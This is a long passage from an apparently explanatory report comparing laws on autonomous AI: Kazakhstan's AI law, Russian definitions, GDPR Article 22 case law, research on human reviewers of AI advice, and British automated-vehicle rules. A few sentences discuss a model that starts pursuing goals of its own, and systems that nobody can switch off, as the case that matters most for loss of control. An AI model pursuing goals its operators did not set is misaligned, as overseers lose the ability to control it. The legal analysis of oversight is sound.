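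If this reading is right, many ordinary programs have high autonomy. A program that automatically sends irreversible payments would qualify, and one that publishes press releases might too. The definition does not depend on how much is at stake, so a program that trades €10 a day is in the same class as one that trades €10 million. Kazakhstan's separate classification by risk could distinguish them, but Article 17 does not combine the two scales.

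An agent that someone can stop midway is harder to classify, because its level of autonomy depends on whether anyone can undo what it has already done. If the office agent has placed forty orders and the suppliers accept cancellations, a person can reverse its decisions and it has medium autonomy. If it has sent forty e-mails containing a confidential price list, stopping it does not undo the disclosure. The same agent may do both in one morning, and the law contains no rule for such mixed systems. The most workable reading is to classify the agent by the least reversible act that its owner allows it to perform alone.

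Smyshlyayeva told senators that driverless vehicles have high autonomy, but this example does not fit the definition easily. An operator can usually correct a driverless taxi's decisions by telling it to change its destination or pull over. Nobody can cancel a decision to brake once the taxi has braked, but that is also true of cruise control. A driverless taxi therefore has medium autonomy if the decision is where to go and high autonomy if the decision is when to brake. Smyshlyayeva was probably using "high autonomy" in the everyday sense that a machine works without a driver.

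### Continuous control

Article 8 requires owners, possessors (those who hold a system without owning it) and users to ensure "continuous control" over an AI system throughout its life cycle, each according to their role. It has no exception for high autonomy. If control includes the power to change a decision, nobody can comply with Article 8 while running a system that fits the definition of high autonomy, so the ban on such systems would in effect remain.

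The two articles are compatible if control means control over the system and not over each decision. A broker who can't reverse a trade can still set limits on the program, watch its positions and shut it down. Article 18 supports this reading because it requires owners who find a risk that their system will do something the law prohibits to act immediately, if necessary by suspending or ending its operation. They can do that only if the system can be stopped. On this reading, the law allows systems whose decisions are irreversible but not systems that nobody can switch off. That would be a sensible boundary, close to the one the draft ban was meant to draw, but parliament didn't write it into the law, which makes it harder to rely on.

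The Institute of Parliamentarism anticipated this problem in its comments on an early version of the bill. The draft required an AI system to remain under the control of its owner, possessor and user at all times. The institute objected that the bill did not explain what control meant or what levels of it there could be. An owner can adjust and monitor an algorithm, but an ordinary customer can change only the settings on offer. The institute also noted that some systems run without anyone intervening, and argued that the lack of constant control there should not count as a violation. It recommended that owners' duties depend on how autonomous their system is.

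Parliament took little of this advice. The signed law replaces a requirement about the state of the system with a duty on people to ensure control, which at least identifies who has to act. But it still does not define control, and the duty varies with a person's role, as it did in the draft. The law also sets out three levels of autonomy but does not connect them to this duty.

Khamidullina and Greshnikov, of the law firm Aequitas, point out that the law also leaves out the developer. It assigns duties to the owner, the possessor and the user, but a company that builds a model may not be any of these. If a foreign company designs an agent so that no one can reverse its acts, the Kazakh business that runs it has the clearest duty to control it, even though that business is least able to change how it works. The lawyers expect developers would still be liable on general grounds, based on their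 role, but a victim would have to prove this in court.

### Why the ban disappeared

The ban seems to have disappeared in the Mazhilis, the lower house, between May and October 2025. The Mazhilis approved the bill in first reading on 14 May. *Kazakhstan forms the rules of the game for artificial intelligence*, an account of that debate on the website of the technology park Astana Hub, still listed "restriction of autonomous systems" among the main approaches. The ban was gone by 23 October, when the Senate first considered the version the Mazhilis had passed. The list of prohibited systems that Senator Bibigul Akkuzhina read out that day contained the same seven items as the signed law.

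The Senate therefore did not remove the ban. It proposed six changes to the AI law, and those that Akkuzhina described concerned insurance and the duty to prevent damage. Kupbayeva reports in *Kazakhstan’s Parliament passes Artificial Intelligence law* that the Mazhilis accepted the Senate's amendments and sent the law to the president. Nobody in the Senate debate explained why the ban had been removed. The draft's ban on identifying people remotely and in real time in public places had also been removed.

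The new definition may explain why the ban was dropped. The ban had no practical drawback under the draft's narrow definition, but under Article 17's wider one it would have outlawed trading programs and, if Smyshlyayeva was right about them, driverless vehicles. A government that wanted driverless vehicles on its roads would have found it hard to keep both the ban and the new definition. Deputies may also have worried about driving research abroad. According to Astana Hub, someone argued in the May debate that strict rules in the EU had done this, and the answer was that Kazakhstan would regulate only high-risk systems strictly. Both explanations are plausible, but the parliamentary record confirms neither.

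Smyshlyayeva explained why parliament had left highly autonomous systems to later law when Senator Sovetbek Medebayev asked who would be liable if autonomous machines caused trouble. He mentioned a Yandex robot that had blocked a government motorcade. She replied that highly autonomous systems were not yet widespread in Kazakhstan and that the country could not regulate them all in the same way, because the rules had to depend on the industry. If the country wanted driverless vehicles on its streets, she said, parliament would have to regulate them separately by law.

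Smyshlyayeva's argument for waiting is more specific than the one the White House gave in 2020. She claimed that a driverless bus and an autonomous medical device need different rules, so neither set of rules belongs in a general AI law. She did not claim that autonomous systems were theoretical. Like the argument from ignorance, hers works better against detailed rules, such as a single testing procedure, than against basic duties that would suit every industry, such as keeping a record of a system's decisions.

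She also told senators that the law provides stricter measures for highly autonomous systems. Apart from reserving them for other laws, it provides none.

### What the reservation does in the meantime

The reservation has some legal effect even before a later law is passed. Article 17 refers to "laws", while other articles, such as the one on automated decisions about personal data, refer to "legislation", which includes rules made by ministries. This suggests that only parliament can write the special rules for highly autonomous systems, as Smyshlyayeva described, and that a minister could not approve them by order.

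It is less clear whether anyone may operate such a system before parliament acts. Smyshlyayeva's remark about driverless vehicles suggests that a law has to come first, but the text of the AI law suggests otherwise. Its list of prohibitions does not include high autonomy, and the word "specifics" implies that later laws will add to general rules that already apply. A broker can therefore probably keep running its trading program under the general duties of the AI law and existing financial law, though a cautious company would want that confirmed.

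Someone harmed by an autonomous system also has to rely on general law, because the Civil Code, Khamidullina and Greshnikov report, has no special provisions on damage from the autonomous actions of AI. A claimant would ordinarily have to prove an unlawful act, fault and causation, and the lawyers consider it "virtually impossible" to prove the fault of a particular programmer or owner when the harm comes from machine learning. They may be too pessimistic about vehicles, because the Civil Code already makes people who operate a "source of increased danger", such as a car, liable without fault. That rule does not cover a customer who loses money because of an autonomous financial agent.

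Insurance might fill part of the gap. The Mazhilis had allowed only voluntary insurance against harm from AI, but the Senate's amendment let later laws require it. Dmitry Mun, the deputy minister for AI and digital development, told senators it was too early to require insurance for medium-risk systems, but the ministry was considering it for high-risk ones. Such a requirement would again depend on risk rather than autonomy. Mun also said the ministry reviews planned government systems so that a person always makes and signs the final decision.

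### The first later law: driverless transport

Parliament has passed one law that fits Smyshlyayeva's description, a package of amendments on digitalisation, personal data, road traffic and advanced transport technology that Tokayev signed on 24 June 2026. The news agency Kazinform reports that the package introduces the terms "driverless motor vehicle" and "unmanned aircraft", and covers their infrastructure and the procedure for using them. Trend's *President of Kazakhstan signs digitalization and transport technology law* adds that it defines terms for air taxis, such as the "vertiports" where they land. Most of the package takes effect sixty days after publication, according to Astana Hub.

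The new law began as a bill on road safety and driver training. The Senate's page on the law shows that the bill's title mentioned only those subjects until the Mazhilis adopted it on 28 May. By the time it passed, the title included advanced transport technologies. The Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Adopts New Road Safety Amendments Including Regulations for Autonomous Transport* (2026) describes the law as a package that also tightens supervision of driving schools and lifts a general ban on warming up parked cars in towns.

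Parliament acted only seven months after it left the subject for later law, and apparently before the driverless taxi service it had in mind was on the roads. *Kazakhstan Plans to Launch Driverless Taxi Service in 2027* (Kemelova, 2026) reported the plan in September. A legislature can therefore postpone rules for autonomous systems and still write them in time.

But driverless vehicles are an unusually favorable case for reserving a subject for later law, because existing law blocks them until parliament acts. Traffic law assumes that every car has a driver, so a company that wants to run driverless taxis has a strong reason to ask for new rules. A company can give an AI agent access to its bank account without any new law, so it has no reason to ask for one. Reserving a subject for later works poorly for technology that can spread without permission in this way.

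No law seems to have followed on highly autonomous systems in general, or on autonomous agents in finance or office work. The reservation has no deadline, and Article 17 does not require anyone to report on whether such systems have become widespread. Kazakhstan's AI ministry may propose improvements to the law, but it has no duty to start with highly autonomous systems. By contrast, the EU's governments assigned the postponed work on general-purpose AI to the Commission in their 2022 common position.

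### Russia's strategy and regulatory concept

The Institute of Parliamentarism criticised the definition of AI in the Kazakh draft and recommended looking at a Russian law of April 2020 on AI experiments in Moscow. That law describes AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions and achieve results comparable to those of human intellectual activity. Kazakhstan's signed law uses similar words to compare the results of AI with those of human intellectual activity, but it does not call AI a set of technologies. Parliament had access to the Russian text, though the similarity doesn't prove that it copied the phrase.

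Russia's policy documents have included strong AI. President Vladimir Putin's national AI strategy of October 2019 makes it a research goal, listing it among the aims of "promising" AI methods. The strategy describes creating universal, or strong, AI as a difficult scientific problem and warns that solving it could have both positive and negative consequences. Like Germany's strategy, it mainly directs research and investment, so this warning placed no duties on developers.

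Putin amended the strategy in February 2024, after language models had become popular. The amended text defines strong AI as AI that can perform various tasks, interact with people and adapt to changing conditions without human involvement. This definition is much easier to meet than the American draft's description because it requires neither consciousness nor human-level ability. A customer-service agent that handles refunds and complaints, and finds a workaround when a supplier's website changes, comes close to meeting it, though few people would call that agent strong AI.

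The Russian government's 2020 concept for regulating AI and robotics, which covered the period to 2024, has no separate regime for strong AI. It is more concerned with delegating particular decisions to AI systems, which it favors where this is useful and does not threaten basic rights or national security. It also favors restricting a technology only where the risk of harm is high. This approach has an advantage over a label such as "strong" because officials can ask of each decision whether a machine should make it, though someone still has to go through the decisions one by one.

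A voluntary code of ethics that Russian companies and institutions began signing in 2021 deals with strong AI more directly. It recommends that signatories work together to identify ways people might create such systems and to prevent the threats they pose, and it says the state should control the use of such systems. The code reserves the subject for the state, much as Article 17 reserves high autonomy for parliament, but it has no legal force.

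### Goals set by a person

Russia's law of July 2026 reportedly defines a large AI model as one that performs many tasks at a level comparable to people, works towards goals that a human operator sets, and has at least one billion parameters.

The parameter count is the easiest of the three to check, since an engineer can read it from the model's files. The 2024 version of Russia's national strategy already defined large foundation models as those with at least a billion parameters that people use for many different tasks. The statute may have taken its figure from that strategy, which imposes no legal duties. A billion is a very low threshold for 2026. OpenAI's GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph but not much more, had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. The threshold therefore excludes very small models but doesn't identify the most capable ones, and it is unrelated to how much a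 model may do on its own.

Russia's definition therefore depends mostly on whether a model performs at a human level on many tasks. The White House's 2020 draft used a similar condition as part of its description of strong AI, which it excluded. Meeting the condition brings a model within Russia's definition, so that definition would cover highly capable general models that the American draft arguably left out. Neither text specifies which people to compare a model with or how to test it.

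The condition about goals creates a different problem, because it describes a model by how somebody later uses it. A model has no particular goal when its developer releases it. The office agent built on it has one because the manager told it to keep the office stocked with paper and toner. If the condition means only that a model responds to human instructions, almost every current model meets it. If it means that a person must set each goal the model pursues, it is hard to apply to agents. The office agent might decide that it needs a cheaper supplier and instruct a second agent to find one. The second agent would then have a goal set by software, in service of a goal set by a person.

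The broader reading is more sensible, because otherwise a company could escape the definition by having one agent give orders to another. But even under the broader reading, a model that starts to pursue its own goals no longer fits the definition, and this is the case that matters most for loss of control. Weitzel's objection to "human-defined objectives", the phrase that the OECD dropped in 2023, therefore applies here too. A court might still hold that the law covered the model because an operator had given it a goal at the start, but the operator could use the wording of the definition to argue otherwise.

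Drafters may have included human-set goals in the definition as reassurance that AI remains a tool. A legal duty would serve that purpose better. If the law required developers and operators to ensure that a model pursues only the goals people give it, they would be in breach if it pursued others. Under the definition, such a model may no longer count as AI, which could release them from their obligations. Kazakhstan's Article 8 is vague, but it rightly makes control a duty, so an owner who loses control of a system still has that duty.

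## European data protection law: rules that apply when no human decides

Kazakhstan's parliament left it to later laws to regulate systems whose decisions nobody can correct. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data, has restricted important decisions that software alone makes about individuals. The article does not mention AI, and it applies regardless of how capable the software is.

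Legal limits on decisions made without a human predate language models. A French law of 1978 provided that no administrative or private decision assessing someone's behaviour could rest solely on an automated profile, and an EU directive gave people across the bloc a similar right in 1995. The drafters didn't need to foresee language models, because the rules depend on the absence of a human decision-maker rather than on the type of machine. Not knowing what future AI will look like is therefore a weak argument against a rule of this kind. But the early wording achieved little by itself, since courts rarely applied the 1995 version.

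### Conditions, exceptions and safeguards

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Verfassungsblog (2023) sets out these conditions in an analysis of the leading case. The GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

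The office purchasing agent from earlier sections doesn't meet these conditions when it orders paper, even if nobody supervises it, because it decides nothing about a person. If the manager asks it to pick the best three of forty job applicants and interviews only those three, the agent probably does meet them, because the other thirty-seven have lost their chance of the job. How the seller advertised the agent doesn't matter here, though it does under the AI Act.

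GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* allows an organisation to automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person has given explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" strictly. In guidance from 2018, they wrote that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. Their example of a case that might qualify is an employer with tens of thousands of applications to sift, so the office manager with forty probably could not rely on the contract exception.

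An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also provide safeguards. These must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision (Eduverse, *Automated individual decision-making*). Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.

Article 22 is therefore a small separate set of rules of the kind that Kazakhstan postponed. It applies when no human makes the decision, and the organisation that controls the data has to comply. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the words "shall have the right" meant that a person had to object first. The EU's Court of Justice settled this in 2023. As the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court treated the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody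 invokes it.

### What counts as human involvement

Whether the rule applies depends largely on the word "solely". Ireland's Data Protection Commission tells the public, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, that processing is automated when it happens "without human intervention". Under a literal reading, one click by an employee would be enough to avoid the rule.

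The 2018 guidance rules out that reading, warning that organisations cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated. The guidance sets no minimum time per case or share of recommendations that a reviewer should reject, so organisations have to judge for themselves whether their reviewers do enough.

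### Credit scores as decisions

A case about a German credit agency, SCHUFA, extended the rule to companies that only supply a score. A lender had refused a woman a loan on the basis of her SCHUFA score. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score and demanded that it erase some of her data. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA argued that it had not made an automated decision, because the lender was responsible for accepting or rejecting the application. A court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself a decision under Article 22.

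The Court of Justice answered yes in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), provided that the third party who receives the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's step counted, the agency could refuse to give an explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it had not calculated it.

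Under the judgment, the agency's legal position depends on how its customers use its scores. The same score could count as a decision if the bank receiving it almost always follows such scores, but as information if the bank often disregards them. The court did not specify how heavily a bank must rely on a score for it to count as a decision. Michalsons notes that it sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court, which was to decide whether a German exemption permitted this kind of scoring.

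### The right to an explanation

When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15 of the GDPR gives the person affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case that began when an Austrian mobile phone company turned away a customer, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost her €10 a month, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and a dispute over enforcing that ruling led to questions about how detailed an explanation must be and whether trade secrets limit it.

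The CJEU held in February 2025 that an explanation of an automated decision must let the person understand and challenge it (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It need not disclose the algorithm, and a complicated formula would not be a sufficient explanation. One acceptable method is to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed the credit check with two more years at the same address.

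A firm that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. Thomas Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*, describes this as a review behind closed doors. Such a review is useful for AI systems generally because it lets an outsider check a system without making its workings public.

### Drivers for Uber and Ola

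Dutch courts have examined human involvement most closely, in disputes over the ride-hailing apps Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling, reports that the drivers received a notice and had no personal contact with the company. Uber argued that employees in its risk team had investigated before it closed any account.

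In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account that its employees had meaningfully taken part in the decisions. The court did find that Ola had made one fully automated decision, and ordered the company to explain it. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the result for Uber on 4 April 2023. It was not convinced that the employees' involvement had been much more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. Uber had to show what the employees contributed as well as that they took part. It is sensible to put this burden on Uber, because a driver can't see what happens inside its offices.

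Other drivers asked Uber about its systems for matching drivers with passengers and setting fares, and asked Ola about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's summaries of the two cases. The appeal court recognised their right to meaningful information about the logic of systems for matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, according to IViR's announcement of an academic event, *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. A system that distributes every trip can determine what a driver earns, even though a single unattractive trip makes little difference.

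The companies could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The drivers needed years of litigation and the support of a campaign group to enforce the rule.

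### One loan application, decided in three ways

Suppose a nurse asks a bank for a €12,000 loan to replace her car. The bank's software recommends refusing because she has moved four times in three years. She moved for temporary hospital contracts and has never missed a payment.

In one version of the bank example, a clerk sees the recommendation along with the applicant's payslips and bank statements. He can ask her about the moves and has the authority to approve the loan, so Article 22 does not apply to his decision, whether he says yes or no. If the recommendation came from an outside agency, however, the SCHUFA judgment also requires checking whether the clerks draw strongly on the agency's score. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below the agency's recommended minimum. If the clerks refuse 600 of them, it would be hard to argue that they draw strongly on the score. If they refuse 980,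 the score is probably a decision in its own right, even though each clerk believed he was using his own judgment.

In another version, the clerk sees only her name, the amount and the recommendation. He handles one file every 12 seconds and has never rejected a recommendation. Under the 2018 guidance, the decision is still solely automated, so the bank needs one of the three exceptions and must provide the safeguards, just as it would if no clerk were involved.

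In the last version of the example, the bank has no clerk, so Article 22 plainly applies. A human becomes involved only if the nurse asks for one, as she has a right to do. That person also needs real authority to change the decision, because confirming every refusal on appeal would protect her no more than confirming every refusal beforehand.

The nurse cannot tell which of the three kinds of bank she is dealing with, because all three might send her the same letter. As with drone strikes, the way to find out is to check the records, provided they show how long each clerk spent on a file, what he could see and how often he disagreed with the software.

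### Do human reviewers correct the software?

Critics object that a rule that applies when no human decides encourages organisations to hire someone for appearances. Paying a clerk to click "confirm" costs far less than a proper credit assessment. In practice, a reviewer may do very little. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

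A low rate of corrections doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because the software might usually be right. Suppose it makes 50 wrong recommendations in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects ten of them and changes nothing else. She has overruled 1% of the recommendations but caught 20% of the errors. Researchers need to know which recommendations were wrong to calculate the second figure, so they often plant the errors themselves.

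In a 2025 study published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues gave hiring and lending decisions to 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the kind of people a bank would employ as reviewers. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI system, others from one designed to be fair. Participants followed both systems' recommendations equally often, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system.

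Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar in 2025. They asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose the groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI system favored one group, participants favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. They were not professional recruiters, but their task resembled reviewing an automated shortlist.

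Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. The suggested category was wrong for 12 of the 40 images in the main test. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors, all trained in using AI. Those who saw advice from a language model with planted errors in three of six cases scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

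The design of the reviewer's job also affects how well they catch mistakes. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in an image-labelling task, and required some of them to correct any mistake they reported. This extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A bank that asks its clerks for a written reason only when they disagree with the software might discourage corrections in the same way.

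Reviewers can do better when they have their own information. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores for some families. Staff did not know about the fault but were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They could see the family's records and had heard what the caller reported. This supports the regulators' advice that a reviewer should consider all the relevant data, though the staff did not catch every error.

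The experiments suggest that qualified reviewers who miss errors are a more serious problem than fake reviewers. A radiologist has the authority and competence to reject the software's suggestions, so her involvement would probably count as meaningful even if she missed half of its errors. The patient would then lose the protection of Article 22 without gaining much from her review.

Adding a person can also make decisions worse. In a 2024 review of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Losses were typical where the AI was more accurate than the person. So there is a reasonable case for giving everyone an explanation and a way to challenge the result, and worrying less about whether a human took part. A person who judges an appeal with fresh evidence, such as the nurse's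 employment contracts, can contribute more than someone who looks over the same data for 12 seconds.

### Britain's change from prohibition to permission

Britain kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU, and has since moved some way towards that alternative. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Parliament put the regulators' test into law but did not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* shows.

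The larger change is that British organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most decisions that count as automated. They must provide safeguards, which include telling people about the decision, letting them respond, and giving them a way to contest it and obtain human intervention. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Mondaq notes that tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data.

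| How the bank decides on the loan | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk weighs the recommendation against other evidence | Article 22 does not apply to the clerk's decision | The new rules on automated decisions do not apply |
| A clerk accepts every recommendation in seconds | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |
| No clerk | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards |

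The British approach gives a bank less reason to pretend that a person makes the decision. If automation is lawful anyway, using a clerk as a token decision-maker saves the bank only the cost of the safeguards, so it might prefer to admit that software decides. But the nurse loses some protection, because a bank in the EU generally has to justify automating her application before it does so, while in Britain she may have to complain after it has refused her.

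The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. On 31 March the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, opened a consultation on guidance about them, according to Erskine-Fox. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement, and could use this power to either rule out or approve 12-second reviews. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for such regulations.

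### The EU's digital omnibus

The European Commission proposed a similar but smaller change in November 2025, as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The proposal would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The nurse's objection that a clerk was available would then have failed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

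National governments resisted the change. The German news site Netzpolitik reported in *Datenschutz-Reform* that the first draft of their position, in February 2026, deleted it and kept the existing prohibition. EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A revised draft in May restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

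EU governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* nor the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists any change to automated decisions in that position. Talks with the European Parliament were to begin once it had agreed its own position. Until the two sides adopt an amendment, Article 22 continues to apply in its 2016 form.

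Britain and the EU started from the same text, so comparing them helps assess the argument that early rules shape later ones. The British Parliament replaced the rule with a single act, even though it had been in European law since 1995. The rule has proved more durable so far in the EU, where it has the support of national governments, campaigners and a growing body of case law.

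## Self-driving vehicles: a separate regime with a legal test for autonomy

European data protection law restricts the decisions that software may make alone, whereas Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets conditions under which software may take over a whole task, and makes a named company answerable for how it performs. The Act is a full example of a separate regime, but most of it is not yet in operation, and the government has not approved any car under it.

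### A law written for drivers

British road law places most of its duties on the driver. Only a driver can commit careless or dangerous driving, so if an empty car runs a red light, there is nobody to prosecute. If a person sits at the wheel while software drives, prosecutors can blame that person for the software's mistake.

Compensation has a similar problem. A cyclist hit by a car normally has to show that the driver was negligent. If software was driving, she might have to prove that the car was defective, which could mean paying experts to examine the code.

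A fatal crash in Arizona showed how ordinary law distributes blame. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly identify her or predict her path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although the company had made the decisions about software and braking.

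### Levels of driving automation

Engineers use a scale to describe how a car and a person share the driving. SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, first published it in 2014. Level 0 cars have no sustained automation, though they may have warnings or emergency braking.

| Level | What the car does | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest and watch the road |
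| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions, such as motorway traffic | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and stops safely if something goes wrong | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

The most important change comes between Levels 2 and 3, when the person may stop watching the road. The difference is hard to see from outside because a Level 2 car can also steer, brake and change lanes for an hour without the person doing anything.

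The levels describe a system's autonomy rather than its skill, so a Level 2 system that handles city traffic may be much more capable than a Level 4 shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace. The level also depends on what the manufacturer designed the system to do. A law based directly on the scale would therefore give manufacturers some choice over which rules applied to them, and Parliament wrote its own test instead.

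### The self-driving test

Under the 2024 Act, a vehicle passes the test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously and the vehicle can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". "Safely" means to an acceptable standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law.

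The test therefore sets separate conditions for autonomy and capability, which many of the definitions in earlier sections did not, and a car has to satisfy both. Autonomy depends on what people are doing, and capability depends on how well the car drives.

The person monitoring the car can be outside it. If a remote operator watches live video with her hand on a joystick, the car is not travelling autonomously. If she looks after forty taxis and responds when one gets stuck, each taxi is probably travelling autonomously. Under Kazakhstan's Article 17, a driverless taxi's level of autonomy depends on which of its decisions count and whether anyone can reverse them. The British test avoids those questions because it depends only on whether someone is watching and ready to step in.

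A car can pass the test on a dry motorway, for example, but fail it on a village lane in snow. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle if satisfied that it passes. The authorisation specifies where and when the self-driving feature may drive, how to switch it on and off, and whether it needs a "user-in-charge", a person in the car who can take control.

This authorisation determines whether a car is legally self-driving, so a driver who ignores the road does not turn a car with driver assistance into a self-driving one. This rule is sensible, because otherwise people could gain immunity by neglecting their duty. Under data protection law, by contrast, a person's behaviour can matter. If a bank clerk approves every recommendation in seconds, the bank's decision still counts as automated.

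### The company and the operator

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", the company responsible for making sure the vehicle continues to pass the test. The company will have to show that it is reputable, financially sound and competent, under requirements that ministers have yet to write. By contrast, an electronic person of the kind the European Parliament considered in 2017 would have had only the money in its fund.

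The company's responsibility is mostly regulatory. If the car does something that would be an offence with a person in control, the government can order the company to fix the problem, compensate road users or pay a penalty. Ministers can also restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and can suspend it on suspicion while they investigate. To decide whether the car broke the law, officials imagine a person at the controls and assume that nothing can be proved about that person's state of mind. They therefore don't have to decide what the software intended or knew, which is a difficulty under many ordinary legal rules.

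A company does not become guilty of careless driving, though. Its main criminal risk comes from hiding safety information or giving false information, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to fourteen years if someone dies or is seriously injured in the kind of incident the information would have warned about. Managers who agree to the deception also commit the offence.

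A case in San Francisco shows why lawmakers might care so much about information. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about twenty feet after another car knocked her into its path. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the department, the company had misrepresented what happened. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal regulators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

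Where a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the journey, such as a taxi that stops on a level crossing. Once this part of the Act is in force, it will be an offence to use a vehicle on the road with nobody able to control it, unless the vehicle has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the vehicle kills someone.

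### One collision under two sets of rules

Suppose a man is reading a novel on a motorway while his car steers and keeps its speed. A van has broken down in his lane with its hazard lights flashing. The car hits the van without braking, and the van's driver suffers serious injuries that cost her £90,000.

If the car has only driver assistance, he is the driver. Reading a book at the wheel is at least careless driving and probably dangerous driving, and he could go to prison. The van's driver can sue him for negligence, and his insurer pays the £90,000. The insurer could try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but it would have to prove a defect, which is difficult if the manual told him to keep watching the road.

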